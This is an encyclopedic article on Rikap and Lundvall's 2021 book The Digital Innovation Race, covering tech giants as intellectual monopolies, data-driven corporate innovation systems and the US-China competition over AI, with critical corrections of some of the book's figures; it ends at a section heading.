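# Cecilia Rikap and Bengt-Åke Lundvall's "The Digital Innovation Race" (2021)

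## The book, its authors and the ideas it builds on

*The Digital Innovation Race* is a short book on the economics and politics of technology by Cecilia Rikap and Bengt-Åke Lundvall. Palgrave Macmillan published it in December 2021. It examines two contests over artificial intelligence (AI). The governments of the United States and China compete for leadership in AI because they expect it to bring economic and military power. A handful of very large companies from the same two countries compete to dominate its development and sale.

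Rikap and Lundvall argue that neither contest can be understood without the other. Governments need the companies for the profits they bring home and for their work on a technology with military uses. The companies need governments for research funding, favourable laws and protection from foreign rivals. But the companies are so large that they also set the rules of online life for hundreds of millions of people, which governments tend to see as their own role. The US government has therefore sued some of the companies it relies on, and the Chinese government has fined some of its own.

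In a plain-language version of their argument for the wire service 360info, the authors call this a relationship of "harmony and conflict". Google, for instance, restricted Huawei's access to essential smartphone apps, which suited the US government and also hurt a competitor. Beijing had long restricted foreign internet companies, which greatly benefited Alibaba, but in 2020 it forced Alibaba to cancel the stock-market listing of its affiliate Ant Group.

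### The authors

Lundvall is an emeritus professor of economics at Aalborg University in Denmark and at Lund University in Sweden. He helped found the field of national innovation systems, which studies how a country's firms, universities and public bodies learn from one another. Rikap has a doctorate in economics from the Universidad de Buenos Aires. When the book came out, she was a lecturer in international political economy at City, University of London, and a researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. She later moved to University College London.

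Rikap's own work concerns corporate power under "intellectual monopoly capitalism", a term she borrowed. In *Intellectual monopoly capitalism and its effects on development* (2021), written for Developing Economics, she asked how the great majority of firms stay profitable while subordinating themselves to a few companies that control the knowledge they need, and what becomes of universities and of countries outside the economic core. Her answer relies on "predation", a word she took from the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who used it in 1899 for a direct relation of plunder.

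Rikap and Lundvall began collaborating at an online meeting almost two years before they finished the book. Their preface emphasises the contrast between a senior European man from the study of innovation management and a young Latin American woman who studies corporate power. They shared a worry that the world was failing to stop global warming and pandemics, even though they think it has enough knowledge to do so. Knowledge does not run out when people use it. People and organisations learn by doing, so use produces more knowledge, and machine-learning algorithms improve in a comparable way as they process data. Rikap and Lundvall blame the failure on both the conversion of knowledge into private property and techno-nationalism, by which they mean state policy that treats technology as a weapon in national rivalry.

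In the preface, Rikap and Lundvall use the example of the Covid-19 vaccine. Taxpayers financed research behind it, drug companies charged prices that enriched their shareholders, and rich countries hoarded the doses. Their complaint extends beyond digital technology to the ownership of knowledge in general, but they think most is at stake in AI.

### Innovation without power, power without innovation

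Innovation studies, Lundvall's field, starts from the claim that firms do not innovate alone. In 1985 Lundvall described product innovation as an exchange between producers and users. For example, a manufacturer of hospital equipment learns what to build from the doctors who use its machines, and the doctors learn from the manufacturer what machines can do. If universities, suppliers and public laboratories also learn from each other in this way, a country's capacity to innovate depends on the quality of the links among all these organisations as well as on their individual abilities. The national innovation system consists of these organisations, their links and the rules they work under.

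As far as Lundvall and Rikap (2022) can tell in *China's catching-up in Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Christopher Freeman was the first to use the term "national innovation system", in a 1982 working paper for the OECD that stayed unpublished for more than twenty years. He connected it to Friedrich List, the nineteenth-century German critic of free trade. List held that every generation inherits a "mental capital" of discoveries and inventions, and that a nation is productive to the extent that it absorbs this stock and adds to it. Neither List nor Freeman concluded that nations should be self-sufficient, since most of the stock lies abroad. Freeman applied the concept to Japan in a 1987 book, and Lundvall edited a volume on national systems of innovation in 1992. Manrique (2020), in *Advanced Introduction to National Innovation Systems*, a review of a textbook that Lundvall co-wrote,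 credits the concept with a fundamental role in shaping public policies for growth through innovation.

Rikap and Lundvall also draw on political economy to examine who captures the gains. They build on the Italian economist Ugo Pagano, whose *The crisis of intellectual monopoly capitalism* (2014) describes a new form of capitalism that emerged over the preceding three decades and is characterised across countries by the monopolisation of knowledge. Pagano argues that the capital of some firms now includes exclusive ownership of much of the knowledge that production requires, which places these firms above other firms and capital above labour. He gives a central place to the 1994 agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which set minimum standards of protection for patents and copyright among members of the World Trade Organization. In his account, closed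 science and closed markets have since grown at the expense of open ones, and the long-run tendency is towards inequality, stagnation and an excessive role for finance.

Pagano had made part of this argument earlier. In *The crash of the knowledge economy*, Pagano and Rossi (2009) called intellectual property rights "super-tariffs", a form of protectionism that few people recognised, and suggested that they were among the roots of the financial crisis then under way.

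Intellectual monopoly is hard to measure. Baines and Hager (2024), in *Rentiership and Intellectual Monopoly in Contemporary Capitalism*, find few if any attempts to measure it from companies' financial accounts. They take this as a symptom of a deeper problem, that scholars have not settled how to distinguish rent (income from control over something scarce) from ordinary profit. Rikap and Lundvall face the same difficulty because they need that distinction. Much of their evidence consists of patents, scientific papers and market values, which are easy to count but do not measure rent directly.

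Rikap and Lundvall join the two traditions because each neglects something the other covers, as they find when reviewing neighbouring theories in *Big Tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development* (2020). Research on global value chains examines the power a lead firm has over its suppliers across many countries. But most of it assumes that the lead firm keeps research in-house and contracts out the manufacturing, so it explains little about who does the inventing. Innovation research recognises that many organisations invent together, but mostly overlooks that some of them are much stronger than others. Rikap and Lundvall cite Lundvall's own work among the examples. The summary of the book in Birkbeck's *The Digital Innovation Race*, a seminar announcement from the University of London college, criticises innovation research more sharply, saying that it has predominantly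 regarded intellectual monopolies as temporary and competition through innovation as a game from which everyone can gain.

The book combines these two ideas to describe research that many organisations carry out but one company ends up owning. Rikap and Lundvall call the network around such a company a corporate innovation system.

The gap was narrower than this suggests. Rikap and Lundvall acknowledge that the economist Dieter Ernst had already described global innovation networks as hierarchies under lead firms. Freeman himself, writing with Francisco Louçã in 2002, remarked that a dominant firm may use a network to keep control of its suppliers, including its suppliers of technology. The book moves this observation from the margin of the field to its centre. Lundvall, at least, does not think his colleagues have followed. In his conference slides *Evolutionary Economics in an era of Intellectual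 Monopolies and Techno-nationalism* (2025), he was still urging economists of innovation to study power and to pay renewed attention to imperialism and "state monopoly capitalism", a much older Marxist term.

### Nine companies, eight chapters

The nine companies are Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft from the United States and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei from China. Lundvall and Rikap give market values for five of them at the end of 2019. These figures are dated and useful mainly for showing the companies' relative sizes when the book was written.

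| Company | World rank by market value | Market value, 31 December 2019 (US$ billion) | Liquid assets, 2019 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 | 1,203 | 134 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4 | 923 | 119.7 |
| Amazon | 5 | 916 | 55 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 569 | 28.8 |
| Tencent | 9 | 461 | 29 |

These five are also the companies Rikap and Lundvall examine most closely in their journal articles, so some of their claims about "tech giants" in general are based on fewer companies than the list of nine suggests.

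Nearly every chapter of the book, subtitled *Conceptualizing the Emerging New World Order*, pairs a body of data with a concept, and the chapters move from companies to technology to the state. The first chapter covers the main actors. In the second, *Tech Giants as Intellectual Monopolies*, Rikap and Lundvall distinguish degrees of intellectual monopoly and place companies that depend on data at the highest. Chapter 3 is about the corporate innovation system.

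Two chapters cover the technology. In the first, *Tech Giants and Artificial Intelligence as a Technological Innovation System*, Rikap and Lundvall use a concept related to Lundvall's national innovation system, but with the boundary drawn around a technology instead of a country. They judge this system by who steers it rather than by how fast it grows, and find the steering by tech giants "problematic". Chapter 5 focuses on Amazon and Microsoft and uses the idea of a technological trajectory, the direction that research tends to take once engineers share a view of which problems matter. To see whether the two companies are converging on the same subjects, Rikap and Lundvall compare the vocabulary of their patents and scientific papers period by period, starting with Microsoft's patents from 1986 and Amazon's from 1996. Patents and papers contain only what a company chooses to disclose, and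 in their article on China, Rikap and Lundvall caution that firms often keep AI technology secret.

Chapter 6 returns to the national innovation system, with China as the case, and to "catching-up", the process by which a latecomer closes the technological gap. Chapter 7 contrasts techno-nationalism with techno-globalism, the opposite tendency, in which research and data cross borders freely. The last chapter, *Alternative futures and what is to be done*, is about policy.

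### A second phase of an older revolution

Rikap and Lundvall treat AI as the core of a second phase of the information and communication technology (ICT) revolution, not as a revolution of its own. Microelectronics was the core of the first phase. The scheme comes from Freeman and the economist Carlota Perez, who argued that technology advances unevenly, in clusters that each reorganise the whole economy, and that a new cluster can change the ranking of nations. Britain led with steam power and textiles. Germany and the United States overtook it with electricity and chemistry, and Japan used the first phase of ICT to catch up with the West.

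Lundvall and Rikap start a new phase with AI because, according to them, hardly anyone could turn its general ideas into broad applications until recently, although researchers had been promising great things from it since the 1950s. Citing the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), they report that AI patents grew by about 8% a year from 2006 to 2011 and by 28% a year from 2012 to 2017. In their own search, they found 38,224 scientific publications on machine learning in 2019, a rise of 635% in ten years. They also borrow a description of machine learning as the "invention of a method of invention", meaning a discovery that also changes how people make discoveries in other fields. Lundvall had earlier helped to distinguish two ways firms learn, through formal science and through everyday doing, using and interacting. He and Rikap suggest that AI now adds a third, digital way on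 top of both.

One number in chapter 1 needs correcting. Rikap and Lundvall write that AI patent applications grew by a factor of 6.5 *per year* between 2011 and 2017, or 650% per annum. At that rate, filings would have grown about 75,000-fold in six years. They cite the same WIPO report as in the article, and the factor of 6.5 almost certainly describes the whole period. That works out at roughly 37% a year, which is still fast enough to support their argument.

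Perez (2024) also places AI inside the ICT revolution, which she dates from the microprocessor of the 1970s. The World Economic Forum's Klaus Schwab had argued that a new industrial revolution had begun, but a study of US patents by Jongho Lee and Keun Lee, which Rikap and Lundvall cite, found no clear sign of a radical break. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm* (2024), a more recent study of patent filings from 2000 to 2016, traces a shift among AI innovators from the core ICT industries to service industries outside ICT. This shift is consistent with AI being either part of the ICT revolution or the start of a new one. More important for the book is Rikap and Lundvall's explicit assumption that AI may have as much power to transform economies as microelectronics had.

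They expect this second phase to concentrate power. Algorithms improve with more data, so whoever has the most data pulls further ahead. AI also depends on supercomputers, telecommunications networks and cloud services, which favour very large operators. Rikap and Lundvall think this explains some of the anxiety among leaders in Washington and Beijing, who fear that a country that falls behind will keep falling further behind.

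The contrast with a more open first phase is less well documented. Japan's rise supports it, as does Freeman's 2002 remark that young software firms were growing rapidly in Eastern Europe, East Asia, Latin America and India. But the first phase also produced Microsoft, which built its early dominance on patents and copyright, and the second phase includes a newcomer, China. China's rise is consistent with Rikap and Lundvall's argument, since they think a latecomer with a vast population and vast amounts of data can still succeed, though a small or medium-sized country has much less chance.

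Rikap (2023), in *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime*, describes industries in which huge incumbents coexist with high rates of entry and exit by other firms. Knowledge can therefore also be concentrated among companies when new firms are numerous, because the incumbents can still control the knowledge those firms produce. In the article on China, the authors even count the algorithms of "Microsoft-backed OpenAI" among the assets in tech giants' hands. How much this part of the thesis can explain depends on whether such a start-up stays under its backer's influence.

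### Reception

Little is on record about how other scholars judged the book. Birkbeck announced an online debate for 9 November 2022, with Rikap as speaker, Daniele Archibugi as discussant and Keith Smith, a veteran of innovation policy, in the chair. Archibugi was a natural choice because Rikap and Lundvall cite him in their last chapter when they discuss public high-tech corporations for Europe, but the announcement predates the debate and so does not record his comments. No review in a journal of innovation studies or political economy has been found. EconPapers counted 17 citations of the book as of July 2025, without indicating whether the citing authors agreed with it.

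## Tech giants as monopolies over knowledge and data

Rikap and Lundvall argue that the tech giants hold a kind of monopoly that grows with use. A patent expires after about twenty years, and rivals can copy many products much sooner. But a company that keeps collecting data can keep improving its algorithms, and better algorithms help it collect more data.

### The data loop

The cycle usually begins on a platform, such as Amazon's marketplace, where the owner brings together people who offer something and people who want it. More shoppers attract more sellers, and vice versa, so a new platform struggles to get started. The owner also records what everyone does there. Rikap and Lundvall think Google offers Gmail, YouTube and Google Maps for free partly because each supplies it with a different kind of data.

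Engineers use these records to train machine-learning algorithms. Google handled about 90% of internet searches when Rikap and Lundvall were writing, and they argue that its algorithms improve with every search they process. Better results bring people back, and their new searches become new data. Amazon uses its records to recommend products. It can also see which independent sellers are doing well before deciding whether to compete with them.

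Cloud computing, the renting of computing power and software over the internet, also gives tech giants data about other companies. When a customer of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), suddenly needs more capacity, Amazon learns that the customer may be growing. Rikap and Lundvall report that Amazon spotted the start-ups Yieldex, Sonian, Engine Yard and Animoto in this way, and all four received early funding. Cloud customers also improve the software they rent, because their data train its algorithm. Rikap (2023), in *Capitalism as Usual?*, calls this software a "black box" because customers cannot read its code.

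Rikap and Lundvall find the common comparison of data to crude oil and data centres to refineries misleading, because a company can burn oil only once but can use the same data again and again. They also think the refined data matter less than the improved algorithm, so the refinery's most important product is "a more productive refinery". Rikap similarly argues that a learning algorithm gains value as it runs, whereas most machines depreciate.

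The loop also depends on expensive equipment. Rikap and Lundvall write that Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft owned more than half of the world's undersea cable capacity. Five companies held over 75% of the cloud market in 2018.

Rikap and Lundvall illustrate each step with examples, but they do not measure how much another billion searches improves a search engine. If the gains shrink quickly, a rival with a tenth of Google's data could offer nearly the same quality. They also note that the tech giants are developing methods that reuse data or need less of it, because privacy laws could restrict the supply. Such methods would protect the companies from these restrictions but would also make exclusive data a weaker defence against competitors.

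### Degrees of intellectual monopoly

Pagano tied intellectual monopoly mainly to patents and copyright. In chapter 2, Rikap and Lundvall argue that it goes far beyond these legal rights, and they rank it in four degrees. The third concerns a general-purpose technology, which most industries can use, such as electricity. The fourth and highest is the data-driven monopoly.

Rikap and Lundvall rank data-driven monopolies highest because they think these companies have monopolised machine learning as a method of invention. The companies use deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of calculation, to find promising new combinations of existing knowledge. They therefore control a way of producing new inventions, not just a particular invention as an ordinary patent holder does.

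Microsoft shows how a company can move beyond an early reliance on patents and copyright. Rikap and Lundvall date its change into a data-driven monopoly to 2014, when it began to put cloud and mobile services ahead of Windows. They infer this from its strategy but do not estimate how much of its income came from data.

Rikap and Lundvall borrow a list of four sources of intellectual rent from the economists Cédric Durand and William Milberg: legal rights, being the only company to know how a whole supply chain fits together, economies of scale in intangible products, and data. These sources overlap. Google, Amazon and Microsoft combine patents with data, which makes it difficult to say how much of their power comes from each.

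### Inventing with others

While the data loop describes what a company learns from its users, Rikap and Lundvall use the term "corporate innovation system" to describe what it gains from other inventors. They took the term from Ove Granstrand, who in 2000 applied it to all the actors and resources that matter to innovation in one company or a group of companies. *Tech Giants' Corporate Innovation Systems* (Rikap and Lundvall, 2021) narrows it to a system that a single intellectual monopoly organises and controls.

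A corporate innovation system grows out of individual projects. A company might involve a university in one invention, then keep working with it until they have a lasting relationship in a particular field. The networks formed this way, together with the company's own laboratories, make up the system. The company sets the general direction and the results it wants, but it cannot plan every step, and its partners carry much of the risk of failure.

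A supply chain is easier to plan than a corporate innovation system because it produces a known product. *From global value chains to corporate production and innovation systems* (Rikap, 2022) gives the example of Apple changing the iPhone's screen weeks before its launch. Managers at Foxconn, Apple's main contractor, woke workers in the middle of the night to make the change. A company can't order a university to make a discovery in the same way. A corporate innovation system also contributes to many products at once and can include competitors.

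Management scholars use "ecosystem" for a group of companies whose products are worth more together, such as phones and apps. They generally assume that nobody manages the group from above. Rikap and Lundvall think that a tech giant manages such a group from above, across several platforms at once, and that it also works with universities that sell no complementary product.

Joint research is the channel Rikap and Lundvall document best. Microsoft had published with more than 4,000 organisations, Google with almost 2,400 and Amazon with more than 750. Some of this work begins with small grants. Amazon received over 800 applications in one round and funded 49. In 2019 interviews that Rikap and Lundvall cite, academics told the journalist Gabriel Popkin that the companies avoided discussing new products with them and usually gave them no share of the profits.

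The companies also help run AI conferences. Rikap counted 22 committee members from Alphabet, 11 from Amazon and 7 from Microsoft at 14 leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2020 (*Evolution of competition and market concentration in the digital economy*). Committee members can influence which research gets attention, though the counts do not show that these people favoured their employers.

A monopolist can also benefit from open-source software, even though anyone can read and reuse its code. Microsoft bought GitHub, a website where programmers share such code, for $7.5 billion in 2018. That year about 19,000 people contributed to Microsoft's code editor on the site. Microsoft had only 7,700 developers registered there, so at least 11,300 of the contributors came from outside the company. Rikap and Lundvall accept that the resulting code is useful to anyone, but argue that Microsoft and its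 peers profit most because they can combine free components with private ones. Free tools can also become industry standards, which makes it easier for these giants to absorb small companies that use them.

App developers keep ownership of their work but pay for access to customers. By August 2020, more than 700,000 developers were building functions for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. They bore the cost of failure and shared the revenue if they succeeded.

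A tech giant can also acquire knowledge by buying the company that produced it. By Rikap and Lundvall's count, Google had acquired more than 200 companies, including the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Amazon more than 100. The word "predation" fits these acquisitions less well than it fits unpaid work, because the sellers were paid for their knowledge.

### The evidence from papers and patents

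Rikap and Lundvall use scientific papers and patents to show that the tech giants take more than they share. They measure joint research by the percentage of a company's papers written with outsiders, and shared results by the percentage of its patents owned with outsiders. They then divide the first percentage by the second. A ratio of 1 would mean that a company shares ownership of its patents as often as it shares authorship of its papers.

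| Company and period | Papers with outside co-authors | Patents with outside co-owners | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, papers to 2019 and patents to 2017 | 719 of 824 (87%) | 13 of 10,063 (0.13%) | 675 |
| Google, papers to 2019 and patents to 2017 | 5,305 of 6,447 (82%) | 0.3% of 25,538 | 274 |
| Microsoft, papers to 2019 and patents to 2017 | 13,622 of 17,405 (78%) | 161 of 76,109 (0.21%) | 370 |
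| Microsoft, 2012–2021 | 13,343 of 15,170 (88%) | 518 of 35,233 (1.5%) | 60 |

The figures for papers to 2019 come from Rikap and Lundvall's article on knowledge predation. The article's ratios are about a hundred times too large (Amazon's is given as 87,257), apparently because Rikap and Lundvall divided a percentage by a fraction. The table corrects the ratios and uses exact counts where the article gives them. The 2012–2021 figures come from Rikap's 2023 essay, and she repeats them in her slides for UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. Both sets of figures use Web of Science for papers and Derwent Innovation for patents.

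Microsoft's ratio is six times higher in one dataset than in the other. The newer dataset contains fewer than half as many patents but three times as many co-owned ones, and Rikap does not explain why. Because so few patents have a second owner, a few hundred more or less can change the ratio greatly. Rikap (2024) still wrote in *Intellectual monopolization on steroids* that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft share between 0.1% and 0.3% of their patents, although her newer figure for Microsoft was 1.5%. The gap between papers and patents is very large by any of these figures, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

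The gap also does not show that the patents came from the joint research. Amazon had more than twelve patents for every paper. If each of its 719 co-authored papers had led to one patent, those patents would make up only 7% of its portfolio. The equivalent figure for Microsoft, using the older data, is 18%. A paper can lead to several patents, but most of the patented inventions may have had no outside contributor. Tracing individual patents to specific collaborations would provide better evidence.

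Companies also have an ordinary reason to avoid co-owning patents. Under US law, each owner can normally use and license a patent without the others' consent, so partners often prefer to let one of them own it and compensate the rest. Rikap and Lundvall give no comparable figure for other industries. If carmakers or chemical companies also co-own only 1% of their patents, the figure is weak evidence about tech giants in particular.

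Rikap (2022), in *Amazon*, found that 13 of Amazon's 10,243 patents were co-owned with another company, but that about a third of the total also listed individuals. The most frequent names, including the founder Jeff Bezos, belonged to current or former employees. She did not identify everyone else, so some of them could be academics.

Finally, a published paper is open to everyone, including Amazon's competitors, and the outside authors may have gained money, skills or reputation from the work. Popkin's interviews suggest that the bargain is often unequal. But to call it predation, one would need to compare what each side contributed with what it gained, which the ratio doesn't measure.

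### Amazon and Microsoft converge

The same kinds of document also show what the companies work on. In *Amazon and Microsoft*, Rikap and Lundvall (2021) conclude from the vocabulary comparison in chapter 5 that the two companies' research is converging on AI. The last patent period they use for both companies is 2014 to 2017, and they split the recent papers at the end of 2017.

Rikap's separate article on Amazon shows how the method works. She extracted the 1,000 most common phrases from its patents and removed stock expressions such as "present invention", which left 901. She mapped which of the most frequent phrases appeared together. Until 2004 the patents mostly concerned searching a marketplace and recommending products. From 2005 to 2011 they spread to advertising, the Kindle e-reader and inventory management, and after that to data storage and machine learning. Patents with common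 phrases containing the word "data" rose from about two a year in 1998–2007 to 312 in 2017, though Amazon's total number of patents also multiplied.

In Rikap's slides, which reproduce a table from the book, "machine learning" is the most frequent research term for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. But computer scientists everywhere were turning to machine learning in these years, so the companies could have ended up with the same vocabulary just by following their field. A comparison with universities or smaller firms would show whether the tech giants were unusual.

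IMD, a Swiss business school, observed in 2018 that the digital giants increasingly offered overlapping services and competed directly, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google all expanding into cloud computing. This competition seems to conflict with the word "monopoly". Rikap and Lundvall accept that Amazon and Microsoft compete in technology, but point out that the two also do research together. Microsoft was Amazon's second most frequent co-author between 2014 and 2019, after the University of California. The monopoly they describe is therefore one that a few companies hold jointly against everyone else.

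### Rentiers or ordinary capitalists?

Critics of capitalism disagree about whether the tech giants are rentiers, who live off ownership rather than production. Durand argued in *Technoféodalisme* (2020) that digital companies extract income much as feudal lords did. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, rejected this in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, a 2022 essay in New Left Review. He wrote that capitalism is "moving in the same direction it always has been" and has always relied on force and privilege as well as markets.

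Morozov sees the tech giants as capitalist companies that invest and innovate to beat their rivals. In 2019, Amazon spent $22.6 billion on research and development, Google $18.3 billion and Microsoft $14.7 billion. This spending supports his view, because companies that simply collected rent would not need such budgets.

Rikap replied in the same journal in 2023. She agrees that capitalism has not ended but denies that this is capitalism as usual. An innovator normally earns extra profit until others copy the invention. In her account, an intellectual monopoly, which she calls a "proactive rentier", makes that advantage permanent but has to keep investing to do so. She adds that Microsoft held cash and short-term investments worth 95% of its annual revenue in 2020, money it could have invested productively. She also thinks that withholding knowledge slows growth, because other companies cannot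 adapt and improve it.

This reply explains how a rentier can invest heavily, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because low research spending would look like rent-seeking and high spending would look like proactive rent-seeking. Deciding between Rikap and Morozov must then depend on whether profits stay unusually high and whether useful techniques spread more slowly than they used to.

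Amazon shows how hard profits are to judge. It reported low or negative margins for years, which Rikap attributes partly to accounting rules that treat research as a cost. When she adds the research spending back, Amazon's margin is positive in every year from 2002 to 2018. But she deducts nothing for older research losing its value, and the spending she adds back includes much of the cost of running AWS, so her calculation overstates the profit. Even a correct figure would not separate rent from a normal return on a risky investment.

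### Do OpenAI and Anthropic refute the thesis?

The book came out about a year before ChatGPT, and what has happened since suggests that exclusive data does not decide who leads in AI. Google, which owns one of the biggest platforms, became a leader, but so did OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic started with a search engine, a social network or a marketplace, yet as of December 2026 their models are among the strongest available to the public. Amazon had exceptionally rich customer data, but Fortune (2024) reported that observers considered it a laggard in generative AI and that it "really needs" Anthropic's models.

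Rikap sees these start-ups as an extension of the corporate innovation system. The start-ups take the risk of developing a new technology, while the tech giants supply computing power and money and collect much of the profit. By October 2023, Alphabet was among the five largest investors in 859 start-ups, and Microsoft in 590. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and later gained an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model.

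According to an unnamed Microsoft source in Rikap's slides, Microsoft had 49% of OpenAI and privileged access to its work, and earned money even when its competitor Salesforce used OpenAI's models. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27%.

Other researchers also emphasise the dependence on cloud companies. Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024), in *Big AI*, describe AI's convergence with the big technology companies and the new dependencies that result. *Platform power in AI* similarly argues that the owners of AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud set the conditions under which others develop AI.

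But a start-up can depend on the cloud without being controlled by one company. Anthropic partnered with both Amazon and Google, so, as Fortune pointed out, the deal would not clearly set Amazon apart from its competitor. A start-up with rare expertise and two suppliers has some bargaining power. Rikap's interpretation holds only if the cloud companies influence what their partners research or take most of the gains, and an investment alone is not enough to show either.

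The two start-ups therefore fit the idea of a corporate innovation system better than the data loop. They needed chips, data centres and capital more than a platform's private records. Rikap distinguishes tech giants from oil companies because tech giants withhold knowledge rather than a physical resource. If their power over AI start-ups comes mainly from computing power, that distinction weakens, and "intellectual monopoly" describes only part of their position.

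The data loop could still matter now that the start-ups have users of their own. Rikap's slides mention ChatGPT as a case of customers doing research for free, since using a service can help improve it. OpenAI might in time become a data-driven monopoly itself. Rikap and Lundvall would then have been right about the mechanism but wrong to expect the established giants to keep its benefits to themselves.

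## The United States, China and the race for AI

Freeman and Perez argue that a new technology can change which countries lead. The leader's skills, factories and institutions suit the old technology, and some of them lose their value as the new one spreads. A follower can then enter the new field without first matching the leader in the old one. Rikap and Lundvall call this a "window of opportunity" and think AI has opened one for China.

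In his 1987 book on Japan, Freeman attributed the country's rise to an active state, its schools and labour market, and the keiretsu, which are groups of companies with shared owners and close informal ties. Japan strictly limited investment by foreign companies. Its own firms learned from abroad by trading, investing overseas and taking foreign products apart to see how they worked.

Lundvall and Rikap emphasize the role of data in China's AI development. The country has well over a billion people, and the number using mobile internet grew from 300 million in 2010 to 900 million in 2020. They cite an estimate that China held 23% of the world's data in 2018.

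Rikap and Lundvall expect whoever has the most data to pull further ahead, so China needed a comparable supply of data that American companies could not access. China's policy towards foreign companies is therefore central to chapter 6, *China's Catching-Up Process and Its Emergence as a Potential Lead Country* (Rikap and Lundvall, 2021), and to the article that parallels it.

### From joint ventures to "indigenous innovation"

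China started differently from Japan. When Deng Xiaoping opened the economy in 1979, the government had too little foreign currency to buy much technology, so it let foreign companies into the Chinese market through joint ventures with state-owned firms, which were supposed to learn from their partners.

Chinese firms learned little from their foreign partners. In 2005 most of China's high-technology exports still came from foreign-owned companies that assembled imported components. Following the researcher Kaidong Feng, Lundvall and Rikap argue that the foreign partners did not want to share their technology and that managers of state-owned firms had little incentive to develop their own. With no Chinese competitors, the foreign companies could earn huge profits from outdated products. Meanwhile, a few Chinese firms that developed their own technology, such as Huawei and the carmaker Geely,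 were becoming more competitive.

In 2006 the Chinese government made "indigenous innovation" the keyword of its science and technology plan through 2020. From then on, foreign investment was meant mainly to build Chinese capabilities. *Artificial Intelligence in the development strategy of contemporary China*, a separate study, also traces the change to frustration over how little technology foreign companies had passed on. It belongs to the tradition of Freeman and Lundvall, so it is not a fully independent check on the book's account.

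The Great Firewall, which the government introduced in 1997, also protected Chinese companies. It combines blacklists, keyword filters and human censors, and it keeps foreign companies out of much internet business, including cloud services. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent filled the gap. Strict banking rules also delayed eBay's launch of PayPal in China, which gave Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, time to grow. But protection was only part of the reason Alibaba beat eBay, because it also had $82 million from SoftBank, Fidelity and other foreign investors. By 2019 Alipay had about 500 million users and Tencent's WeChat Pay 900 million, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States.

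The state also paid for research. By the end of 2017 the Chinese Academy of Sciences had published more than 26,000 papers on AI, more than any other organisation. Private companies contributed much less than in the United States, where they wrote about a fifth of AI papers. Lundvall and Rikap think Chinese tech giants could contribute less because they could draw on the universities. Alibaba developed a video-editing tool with Zhejiang University and later set up joint institutes with it, but by May 2021 the two had not applied for any patents together.

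In July 2017 China's State Council announced a plan to make the country the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030. The planners acknowledged gaps in basic research, algorithms, semiconductors, software and skilled labour.

### Strengths and weaknesses around 2019

To see how far China had come, Lundvall and Rikap counted the scientific papers from 2019 that used certain terms and had at least one author based in each country.

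| Term in the paper | Papers worldwide | With a US-based author | With a China-based author |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Machine learning" | 38,224 | 11,113 (29%) | 8,502 (22%) |
| "Deep learning" or "neural network" | 66,202 | 14,685 (22%) | 23,186 (35%) |

These counts are old, and even for 2019 the leading country depends on the search term. Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, so the lead may change partly because researchers in each country prefer different terms. Lundvall and Rikap also warn that Chinese totals in general overstate the country's position, because every province subsidised patents and universities tied pay and grants to the number of publications and patent applications.

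Rikap and Lundvall list China's weaknesses as chips, top talent, technical standards and software platforms, the same ones that worried its leaders. In 2017 China had about 18,000 AI researchers, compared with 28,000 in the United States and 43,000 in Europe. Chips were the most serious problem. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung led the world in chip production, but they could not make advanced chips without American design technology. The US government could therefore veto sales to China, and in 2020 it forced suppliers to cut off Huawei. Rikap and Lundvall cite Dieter Ernst's forecast that SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, would need at least a decade to catch up with TSMC.

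### The American response

In chapter 7, Rikap and Lundvall describe the United States as a leader defending its position. Their main example is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its members included Microsoft's chief scientist and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and later all of Amazon.

In 2021 the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It wanted the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead" in advanced microelectronics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that the commission called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on semiconductors.

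The commissioners also proposed that the government finance most AI research, with companies and universities carrying it out, and strengthen intellectual property rights over AI and data. Rikap and Lundvall point out in their 360info article that this would let the tech giants keep the gains from taxpayer-funded research. The commission's membership shows a clear conflict of interest, but it does not show that the companies' influence produced these proposals, because officials had their own military reasons to want much the same policies.

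Rikap and Lundvall see the companies as techno-nationalist when they advise governments and techno-globalist when they do business. Microsoft and Amazon publish research with Chinese universities, and Alibaba and Tencent run laboratories in the United States. A company can gain from both, since national rivalry brings subsidies and protection while open borders bring talent, customers and data.

### How states and tech giants shape each other

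Lundvall and Rikap use "co-evolution" to describe how a country's innovation system and the corporate innovation systems of its tech giants change each other over time. The state supplies researchers, infrastructure and a favourable home market, then comes to depend on the companies that grow strong with this support. The US National Security Agency also gets data from Google, Apple and Facebook, according to 360info, and Chinese companies likewise supply data to their government.

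A company that a state depends on can become its rival. Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group was moving into credit, a field that state-owned banks dominated. Just before Ant was due to sell shares in Shanghai in 2020, the government announced new antitrust rules for digital companies and stopped the sale. It then subjected Alibaba and Tencent to requirements closer to those for commercial banks. The central bank wanted Ant to hand its credit data to a state-controlled scoring company. Rikap and Lundvall report that the authorities also fined Alibaba $2.75 billion.

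Rikap and Lundvall interpret this as a power struggle in which the state defended its own banks against private companies. Ordinary financial regulation could also explain much of it, because a company that lends like a bank would face similar rules in many countries. The demand for Ant's data supports their interpretation better than the halted sale does, because meeting it would have transferred an asset, and not just a risk, from the company to the state.

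### Are the Chinese giants national companies?

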